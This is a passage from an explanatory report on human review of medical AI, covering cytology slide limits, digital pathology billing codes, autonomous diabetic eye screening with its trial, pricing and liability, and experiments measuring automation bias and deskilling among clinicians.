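The task force also recommended a full manual review of at least 15% of machine-scanned slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. This sets a minimum for how often people look beyond what the machine selected. A cytotechnologist could skim these slides, but skimming a whole slide still takes time, so the recommendation is harder to meet with just a click.

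### Codes for scanning tissue slides

Pathologists also diagnose disease from slides of thinly sliced tissue, taken in a biopsy or an operation. Many laboratories now scan these slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen and software can analyse them. The CPT list gained 13 codes for this scanning in 2023, 0751T to 0763T, and 30 more in 2024, 0827T to 0856T. Each is an add-on to the code for a particular examination. For example, a laboratory that scans slides for an ordinary biopsy may report 0753T along with 88305, the code for the examination.

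The codes cover the work of staff who scan slides. A pathologist who bills only for reading the images should not use them, according to the College of American Pathologists' *How to Use the New Digital Pathology CPT Codes*. A laboratory also may not report them for scanning done solely for archiving, teaching, or training and validating AI.

These codes also don't guarantee payment. The American Medical Association's *CPT Category III Codes* (2026) explains that the T marks a temporary code for an emerging service, and that such codes have no relative value units, so each insurer decides whether to pay. They generally expire after five years unless the CPT panel extends or replaces them. The College of American Pathologists urges its members to report them anyway, because evidence of widespread use could help win permanent, paid codes.

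### Prostate software and the pathologist's diagnosis

Paige Prostate, software that the FDA authorised in 2021, looks for cancer in scanned slides of prostate biopsies. The pathologist first reviews the whole image. If the software detects suspicious tissue, it then marks the most suspicious spot for another look, and the pathologist makes the diagnosis. In the study behind the authorisation, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images with and without the software, and the software raised the share of cancers they detected by about 7 percentage points on average. As with CAD for mammograms, the benefit in ordinary practice depends partly on whether doctors really search the image first. Experimenters have found that wrong AI output can sway pathologists too.

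The scanning codes pay nothing for running software like this or for rejecting its mark. Five new temporary codes, effective January 2027, cover AI analysis of slides for a different purpose. One of them, 1107T, is for software that estimates a prostate cancer patient's ten-year risk of the cancer spreading or causing death. The other four cover bladder, pancreatic and breast cancer. In July 2026 CMS proposed hospital outpatient rates of $350.50 for each of the two bladder codes and $750.50 for the pancreatic one, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA Releases Cat III Codes* (2026).

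A pathologist can check a mark on a slide by looking at the tissue under it, but cannot check a ten-year risk estimate that way. They can confirm that the slide belongs to the right patient, that it contains cancer and that the scan is clear. They can also notice if the estimate is very different from what the tumour's grade suggests, but they cannot see whether a 12% risk should have been 18%. The descriptions of the five codes do not require a doctor's interpretation and report, which is consistent with the revised Appendix S. Studies that follow patients for years are a better safeguard for software that estimates long-term risk than a doctor's signature on each result.

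### No daily limit for tissue slides

No federal workload limit covers pathologists who review AI-marked tissue slides. The limit of 100 slides a day applies to cytology, the examination of loose cells such as those in a Pap smear. Pathologists who screen cytology slides need not count tissue slides, or cytology slides that someone else has already examined, towards that limit. The regulation therefore restricts initial screening but not how many of other people's findings a pathologist can confirm in a day.

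That made some sense when a cytotechnologist had to search hundreds of thousands of cells and the pathologist only had to judge the few already marked. It makes less sense if software does the first search of a biopsy and the pathologist is the only human who looks. The pathologist then has the cytotechnologist's old task of finding what the first look missed, but the cytology rules don't set a minimum time for it or require rescreening.

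The Enhancing CLIA Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would extend the definition of a laboratory to facilities that examine patients' digital laboratory data. It would also require periodic updates to the regulations, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Regulators could use those updates to set limits for digital tissue slides.

### Do fixed limits become outdated?

The main objection to a fixed ceiling is that software changes faster than regulations do. Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep system, now sells the *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, which uses AI to select cells from a digital image of the slide. Hologic advertises about 50% less review time per case, but each fields-only slide still counts as half a slide toward the ceiling. At that count, the ceiling works out to 2.4 minutes a slide. If a cytotechnologist needs only 1.2 minutes, the ceiling prevents them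 from screening twice as many slides with the same care. Where trained staff are scarce, women could wait longer for results.

The cytology rules are more flexible than this suggests. The regulation fixes the total at 100 slides but also requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated systems, so the FDA can change how much each slide counts without changing the total, as it did in 2010. The greater danger may be raising limits too soon, as the FDA did in 2003 based on extrapolated figures. Faster review justifies a higher limit only if cytotechnologists still catch abnormalities at that speed over a full working day.

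In *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an FDA official, suggested a more individual method. The imaging system would record how long each cytotechnologist took over each kind of review and update that person's slide counts every few weeks. This would adapt quickly to better software, but it would also reward rushing, because a cytotechnologist who halved their review time would soon be allowed more slides. Gutierrez proposed keeping the counts within a range based on timing data from 102 cytotechnologists, which would limit this problem but not eliminate it.

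Moriarty first decided what share of abnormalities a laboratory should detect and then set the workload at which its staff achieve it. New York has similarly tied higher limits to accuracy. Its standard limit is 80 Pap slides a day, but a laboratory director may allow up to 96 for an experienced screener with documented accuracy. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the maximum to 100 and deleting that exception, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Laboratories would still have to set individual limits, but a screener would no longer need special approval to exceed 80.

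Setting slide limits by accuracy requires enough errors to measure, and better software makes errors rarer. If it halved the number of misses, the cytotechnologist in the earlier example would show about two in six months instead of four, far too few to base a personal limit on. Laboratories would then have to rescreen a larger share of negative slides or mix in slides with known abnormalities.

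## Diabetic eye screening with no human reader

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, and early treatment works best. Fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes get the recommended regular eye exams. Since 2018, primary care clinics have been able to screen patients with diabetes using software that decides whether they need to see a specialist. No doctor has to examine the images or sign the reading, so there is no human review that could become a formality.

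### What happens at the clinic

The first such system was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, from the Iowa company Digital Diagnostics. During an ordinary diabetes visit, a clinic staff member takes two photographs of each retina. Within seconds, the software checks whether the photographs are sharp, well lit and aimed at the right area. If not, it prompts the staff member to retake them, and after repeated failures it recommends drops that widen the pupil.

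Once the images are good enough, the software looks for signs of damage such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines these into a single result. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should return for screening in a year. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how the result enters the patient's health record without a specialist's involvement. The clinic's doctor can still refer a patient whom the software has cleared, for example because of blurred vision, but isn't expected to interpret the photographs.

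### The trial behind the FDA's decision

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy to test IDx-DR. Existing staff at ten primary care sites ran the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, along with cross-sectional scans of the retina using optical coherence tomography (OCT). Graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin then decided who had more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina. Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, founded the company that makes the software.

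The centre completed its grading for 852 patients. The table compares its findings, based on the photographs, with the software's results.

| Software's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 |
| Do not refer | 25 | 556 |
| Images not good enough | 10 | 23 |

For the 819 patients who received a result, the researchers estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7% after statistical adjustment. The sensitivity estimate exceeded the target of 85%, but its uncertainty range, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below it. Another 40 patients had no completed grading from the centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

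The 33 patients with inadequate images are a smaller problem if the clinic refers them all. Counting them as referrals gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, so the main drawback is some unnecessary appointments.

The lack of a human reader matters most for negative results. A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers, if they attend, and can correct a false alarm, but nobody routinely checks the patients it clears. In the trial, about one in 23 cleared patients (25 of 581) had the disease. The rate would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers deliberately recruited some patients at higher risk. The software missed one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their vision, and four of the 51 when the researchers also counted swelling found by OCT.

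A human check would not necessarily have been better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists (eye doctors) who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against a similar standard. But those studies had different patients, and the doctors were not reading the same photographs as the software.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020, and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS later became the third cleared system, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients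 in total. Digital Diagnostics has tested a handheld-camera version of its own system that needs only one image per eye.

Good results for one product do not mean that others work as well. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. The researchers did not name the products, so a clinic could not use the results to choose one.

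A screening programme can have people read some of the images rather than all or none. Researchers have evaluated software as the first reader for England's national screening programme, with people grading every case the software flags and a random 10% of those it clears. Like the compulsory rescreening of Pap smears, rechecking a sample of cleared cases is more useful for measuring errors than for correcting them. At the trial's error rate, rechecking 10% of 10,000 cleared patients would reveal up to 43 misses, depending on how good the second readers were.

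### Three codes, by who reads the image

The CPT list has three codes for retinal screening photographs, depending on who or what produces the report. Under 92227, clinical staff at another location review the images. Under 92228, a doctor or other qualified professional at another location interprets them. Under 92229, introduced in 2021, software analyses them on the spot. Corcoran Consulting Group's *Ophthalmic Imaging CPT Codes and Payment Data* (2026) gives the national Medicare rates.

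| Code | Who or what reads the images | Medicare rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff, remotely | $18.70 |
| 92228 | Doctor or other qualified professional, remotely | $30.39 |
| 92229 | Software, at the clinic | $46.76 |

Medicare therefore pays 54% more for the software's reading than for a doctor's. The difference is explained by how CMS set the fee.

Because no doctor reads the images, CMS treats 92229 as a service with practice expense but no physician work. Its formula divides practice expense into direct costs, such as the staff time, supplies and equipment used for a particular patient, and indirect costs, such as office overheads. CMS has usually treated software and licence fees as indirect. It estimates indirect costs partly from a survey of medical practices in 2007 and 2008, when few services consisted mainly of software. The formula could therefore account for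 a technician's time taking photographs, but not easily for the fee a clinic pays the software company for each analysis.

CMS declined to count a per-use analysis fee when it set payment rules for 2021. It agreed that Medicare should account for the cost of AI but conceded that AI was "not well accounted for in our practice expense methodology", as quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule* (2020). It left Medicare's regional contractors to set the price for 2021.

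In 2022 CMS set a national price by borrowing the value of another code, a method called a crosswalk. It chose 92325, for modifying a contact lens, according to Health Policy Alternatives' *HPA Summary of CY 2022 PFS Final Rule Part I* (2021). CMS acknowledged that the two services were very different but thought their total costs were similar. The $46.76 fee is therefore an estimate based on that comparison and doesn't measure the software's actual cost or benefit. If the code keeps its present value, the lower conversion factor will reduce the fee to about $45.68 in 2027.

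A clinic also keeps more of the fee when it uses software, because under 92228 the clinic that takes the photographs shares the payment with the remote doctor. In an older example from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Billing Interpretation of Fundus Photos*, the doctor received $21.06 and the clinic $13.78. If the split is still similar, the clinic gets about $12 of the 2026 fee. It would then earn more from software if the software company charged less than about $35 a patient, ignoring other costs.

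Medicare's rules on same-day billing may also favour software. Corcoran Consulting Group lists ordinary office visits among the services that a practice generally can't bill on the same day as 92227 or 92228. Its list for 92229 doesn't include them, but that list is only partial. The difference matters to a clinic that wants to photograph patients' eyes during their regular diabetes visits.

The Medicare fee for 92229 includes no payment for rechecking the result. Other insurers may pay much less. Alabama Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* set a rate of $28.08 for one screening a year, starting in October 2023.

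### Slow uptake despite a national price

Shah and colleagues (2024) searched for the new code in the records of nearly five million patients with diabetes at 62 American healthcare organisations between 2019 and 2023, according to Hutton's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2024). Only 3,440 had received AI screening, about 0.09% of the patients with diabetes since the code began.

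In the organisations studied, use of AI screening hardly changed after CMS set a national price, going from 58 patients per 100,000 in 2021, when contractors still set the price, to 58.6 in 2023. Remote reading by people rose by 185% over the same two years, although Medicare paid less for it. The organisations were not nationally representative, and more than 80% of the patients who received AI screening were in the South, so a few health systems may have had a large effect on the figures.

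*AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the consulting and law firm Manatt, counted Medicare claims for services with AI-specific codes. The number of patients receiving these services rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023. Retinal screening, the only service in the analysis with a national price, was among the five most used but did not rank first. Nearly 100,000 patients had received coronary artery analysis by 2023. Almost 40,000 had received an AI analysis of a heart tracing, whose code was new that year, and Manatt thought a Mayo Clinic trial probably accounted for much of that use.

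These figures stop at 2023, and use has probably grown since. At a conference in October 2025, Abràmoff said total payment for autonomous eye screening had risen over the previous two years, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI in Ophthalmology* (2025). *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR. Neither claim shows how many patients each clinic screens.

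### Payment, convenience and awareness

Abràmoff told the conference that payment was "very, very important", and few clinics would probably buy the system without it. But autonomous eye screening did not spread quickly after Medicare began paying for it, as CAD for mammograms did. A likely reason is that mammography practices added CAD to an examination they already performed. A primary care clinic has to start a new service, with a camera, trained staff, a place to take the photographs and a connection to its health records. A clinic that screens 200 Medicare patients a year would receive about $9,350 a year to cover all of this and the software.

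Convenience has a clearer effect on whether patients get tested. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some young people had the AI examination at their diabetes clinic and others were referred to an eye specialist as usual. All of the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. The trial changed the place and time of the examination as well as the reader, so it does not show how much of the difference was due to the software. Abràmoff is also an author of this paper.

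Screening programmes with human readers have also benefited from moving the camera into primary care. One university's programme raised its screening rate from 49% to 63% despite weak finances, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. At Johns Hopkins, testing between 2019 and 2021 rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted LumineticsCore than at those that did not, according to Optometry Times' *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*. The two results come from different patients and periods, so they can't show whether human or AI reading works better, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from offering the test where patients already are.

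One practical advantage of software over a remote reader is that the patient can learn the result before going home. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), Leong, Wolf and colleagues at Johns Hopkins studied whether this helps patients reach a specialist. Among 3,745 adults with diabetes whom primary care clinics had referred to the university's eye institute, they compared patients who had an ordinary referral from their clinician with patients who had a positive or inconclusive AI result. After adjusting for medical and social differences, they found that AI screening was associated with higher attendance among African-American patients (p = 0.02).

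T. Y. Alvin Liu, one of the researchers, said that immediate results with clear instructions made patients more convinced they needed care (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, 2026). This is plausible, since a patient who has just been told of possible eye damage has a better reason to keep an appointment than one who is due for a check. But it means the study compared patients who had different information as well as different kinds of screening. A doctor who gave a positive result on the spot might have had the same effect.

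The finding is also statistically fragile. The researchers described the analysis as exploratory, and an earlier version set out to find which subgroups benefited most. If they had tested five unrelated subgroups, chance alone would have produced at least one result this strong about 10% of the time. *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* (The Ophthalmologist, 2026), a summary of the research, extends the finding to AI-screened patients in general, which the published abstract does not do. Liu said it has yet to be shown whether better access protects patients' sight in the long run.

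Awareness is the hardest influence to measure. Shah and colleagues named lack of awareness as a barrier, along with cost, the difficulty of fitting the system into a clinic's routine, and the need for FDA approval of the software for particular cameras. Some clinics may know about the software but not how to bill for it. In May 2026 the American Medical Association was still answering questions about when to use the three codes in its coding newsletter, CPT Assistant (*Coding Clarification*, 2026).

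None of these studies changed payment while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could come closer in Alabama, where Medicaid began paying for 92229 in October 2023, by comparing the same clinics' Medicaid and Medicare patients before and after that date. If screening rose only among the Medicaid patients, payment would be the likely cause, since both groups would have had the same cameras, staff and software.

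### Who answers for a missed case

Digital Diagnostics has long maintained that the maker should be liable for its software's mistakes. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability". In the American Medical Association's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Abràmoff argued that a primary care doctor who uses the system is in effect outsourcing the eye examination, and so should not be liable for how well the AI performs it.

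Abràmoff added that this was now the association's policy. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* likewise describes the policy as making developers of autonomous systems responsible for managing liability. The policy influences doctors and perhaps companies that want to sell to them, but it does not bind courts. The association has an interest in the policy because it protects doctors from lawsuits, and the company does because it makes the product easier to sell.

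The company bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News' *Recent developments artificial intelligence and accompanying liability risks*. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer assumes liability by contract and calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". The contracts with clinics do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the company covers a clinic's legal costs, caps its payments or excludes some kinds of error. No public lawsuit over a missed case appears to have tested the company's promise.

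The case for this arrangement depends on who can prevent an error, and most primary care doctors are not trained to grade retinal photographs. If a rule had required them to sign each result in the trial, they would probably have signed all 25 false negatives. Signing would then have caught no errors, but it would have let a patient's lawyer blame the doctor. In the first section's formula, the doctor's check would add almost no chance of catching an error, so neither a higher fee nor a greater threat of lawsuits could make it worthwhile.

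The maker, by contrast, chooses the training data, the cameras and the threshold for referral, and an improvement to the software reaches every clinic. In the trial, the software missed four of the 51 patients with vision-threatening disease, or about five per 1,000 people screened. If 1% of such misses led to a paid claim of $300,000, as assumed in the first section, the maker's expected cost would be about $15 per screening, nearly a third of the Medicare fee. Halving the misses would save the maker roughly $730,000 per 100,000 patients. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a maker that pays for errors could profit from research that no single reviewer would have reason to fund.

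The argument for screening without a human reader is weaker where a qualified reader is available, because a remote ophthalmologist can catch some cases the software misses. It is strongest where the alternative is a signature from someone who can't read the image, or no eye examination at all.

### What remains with the clinic

Even if the maker is responsible for a wrong reading, the clinic must still select suitable patients, take the photographs correctly, explain the result and arrange any referral. If the software detects disease and nobody tells the patient, the clinic is at fault. According to the Imaging Technology News article, a doctor who disregards such a device's diagnosis may also be liable if the patient is harmed.

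AEYE Health's *Meta-Analysis Shows AI Screening Triples Diabetic Eye Referral Completion in US Clinics* reports that patients complete only 12% to 22% of ordinary eye referrals in American primary care. AEYE Health sells a competing system, so it has reason to stress how badly ordinary referrals work. But if the true rate is anywhere near that low, more patients may go untreated because they never see a specialist than because the software misreads their images.

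IDx-DR looks only for diabetic retinopathy, which leaves the clinic with further responsibility. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred only five. It also referred only 13 of 26 patients with changes that can indicate macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The FDA had not authorised the software to detect these conditions, so the maker could reasonably refuse responsibility for not referring these patients. But a patient may take "no retinopathy detected" to mean "your eyes are healthy", and a clinic that doesn't correct this misunderstanding may discourage a full examination.

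The authorised use also excludes patients with known retinopathy. The Medicare contractor Noridian advises that once a clinic has detected retinopathy, the patient should be under an ophthalmologist's direct care. If a clinic keeps screening such a patient with the software, the maker's promise may not cover the result.

The promise also does not stop a patient from suing the doctor. The patient has not signed the contract between the clinic and the maker, and can sue both, using product liability law against the maker. The contract then helps determine which of them pays. AJMC (2026) reported in March that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI, although hospitals can be liable too.

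A doctor who relies on the maker to pay claims needs it to stay in business. Retinopathy can progress for years before a patient loses sight, so a claim over a screening in 2026 might not arrive until 2030. If the company had closed by then, its contractual promise might be worth little. Its insurance might not help, because many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Before giving up human review because of such a promise, a clinic could ask for proof of insurance that also covers claims made after the contract ends.

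## Experiments on readers shown wrong AI output

Researchers measure automation bias by giving doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong, often because the researchers inserted the errors, and recording how often the doctors follow the wrong advice. The experiments show how well doctors catch the AI's errors by looking at the image after seeing its answer.

### How the experiments work

Researchers choose cases whose right answer they know, for example from a biopsy, later scans or a panel of experts. Readers then judge the cases with AI advice, some of it wrong. In the most informative design, the same readers also judge the same cases without advice, usually weeks apart so that they forget the images. The harm from wrong advice is how much less accurate readers are with advice than without it on the cases the AI got wrong. Some experiments have no unaided reading and compare accuracy under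 wrong advice with accuracy under right advice. That gap is usually larger because it also includes the benefit of right advice.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reader follows a wrong flag, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the software flagged a harmless spot. In an error of omission, the reader misses something because the software did not flag it.

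Readers who become less accurate when shown wrong output may still be right to rely on the software. Suppose a reader alone is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the software is right in 18 of those. A reader who always defers to the software improves from 80% to 90% but gives up correct answers in the other eight. An experiment that counted only those eight would make deferring look harmful, even though it raises overall accuracy.

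### Wrong advice on mammograms and brain scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

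| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. If those 12 were harder than the others, their difficulty explains part of the gap. Choosing the wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer.

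A 2026 study led from the University of Nottingham provides better evidence on omission, because it used a commercial AI tool's real mistakes and included an unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then again with the tool six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. All ten used the tool in the second round, so the order could have affected the results, though practice would be more likely to raise sensitivity than to lower it.

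Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at these cancer cases when they had the tool. Their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47, and each pause lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had not marked it. A log that records whether a radiologist opened the images would not detect this.

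Unexpectedly, the readers' specificity on the 14 healthy cases with false flags rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. The tool scored each flag out of 100 and displayed those scoring 10 or more, so a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that already worried them. On one healthy mammogram with flags scored 10 and 35, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when reading unaided, but only two did with the tool.

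False AI flags misled readers in a 2025 study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms. They followed deliberately wrong advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

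Looking less at unmarked areas can also be useful. In a Dutch-led study, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The same shift in attention helps when the AI has marked the right place but does harm when it has missed the cancer.

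Wrong advice may mislead readers whether it comes from a person or a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A senior doctor who reads a resident's draft before looking at the scan may therefore be misled in much the same way.

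### Pathologists working against a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. One common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead doctors to trust an unreliable test result. Participants judged 20 images unaided, then judged the same images two weeks later with a real AI model, which was highly accurate on only about half of them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

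The model reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants moved their estimate across the 25% line to agree with the model, correcting an error in 29 cases and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers therefore put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560).

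That figure could be too low, because the 560 estimates include many in which the model was right and could not have misled anyone. It could also be too high, because people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the line without any advice, and no group did both rounds unaided to show how often.

The countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 under time pressure and 19 without it. Errors in the reversed cases were larger under pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases chance could easily explain the difference. The clearest effect was on how far participants moved towards the model's figure, which the researchers measured as follows:

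reliance = change from first estimate ÷ (change from first estimate + remaining distance to the AI's figure)

Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the AI, which is a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, so time pressure made people rely on the AI somewhat more, whether or not it was right. Doctors paid by the case also work under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this pressure comes from the volume of work waiting, not from a clock on each image.

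*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that participants with more experience relied less on the model, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates. Participants who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. A reviewer may therefore feel sure of a final answer partly because the software agreed.

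### Radiologists who gave good advice too little weight

The largest of these experiments found the opposite fault. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

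The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, however, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. With the predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates closer to the AI's and spent about 4% longer on each case.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model uses odds, the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and takes logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence can be added together:

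final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A reader who combined the two sources correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and independent evidence from the AI multiplies the odds by ten. The correct estimate is then 71%, but a radiologist with the weights from the model would estimate 35%.

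The radiologists also counted some evidence twice. Their estimates and the AI's came from the same X-ray, so one faint shadow could raise both, but the radiologists treated the AI's figure as an independent opinion. This helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the combined evidence justified lowering them. The AI helped most when it gave a very low chance of disease, and on average the benefit and harm cancelled out.

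*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the radiologists' data alongside data from a new experiment and likewise found that people gave AI advice too little weight in both. The effect may be larger or smaller with newer software, because the chest X-ray algorithm dates from 2019. If radiologists were equally reluctant to follow a more accurate system, they would give up more accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus, and the chance rose as their estimates came closer to the specialists' verdict. The incentive made no significant difference to the results. These radiologists were already spending nearly three minutes on each patient, so the test is weak evidence about whether money could persuade a doctor who signs drafts unread to open the images. But the result suggests that paying careful doctors for accuracy won't by itself teach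 them how much to trust the software.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case for one common lung finding. The best arrangement usually left the decision to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Even when the researchers assumed that a missed diagnosis was very harmful, radiologists took part in only about half the cases. This is evidence against requiring a doctor to approve every AI output, at least while doctors combine AI predictions with their own judgment this badly. However, the result depends on a single panel's judgment of the right answer, and the calculation treats one finding at a time, while a radiologist has to look for everything on the X-ray.

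### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors working without it.

A 2025 trial tested whether wrong AI advice misleads doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's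 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. Neither group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the second group did not get. Even so, the trial shows that training in AI does not fully protect doctors from its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 doctors in which adding accuracy ratings to similarly flawed advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

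### Colonoscopy and lost skill

A doctor who uses AI every day might also get worse at working without it. That would weaken the doctor's review of AI output over time, because finding what the software missed takes the same skill as searching unaided. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall) on the screen as the camera moves.

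Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it in late 2021. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

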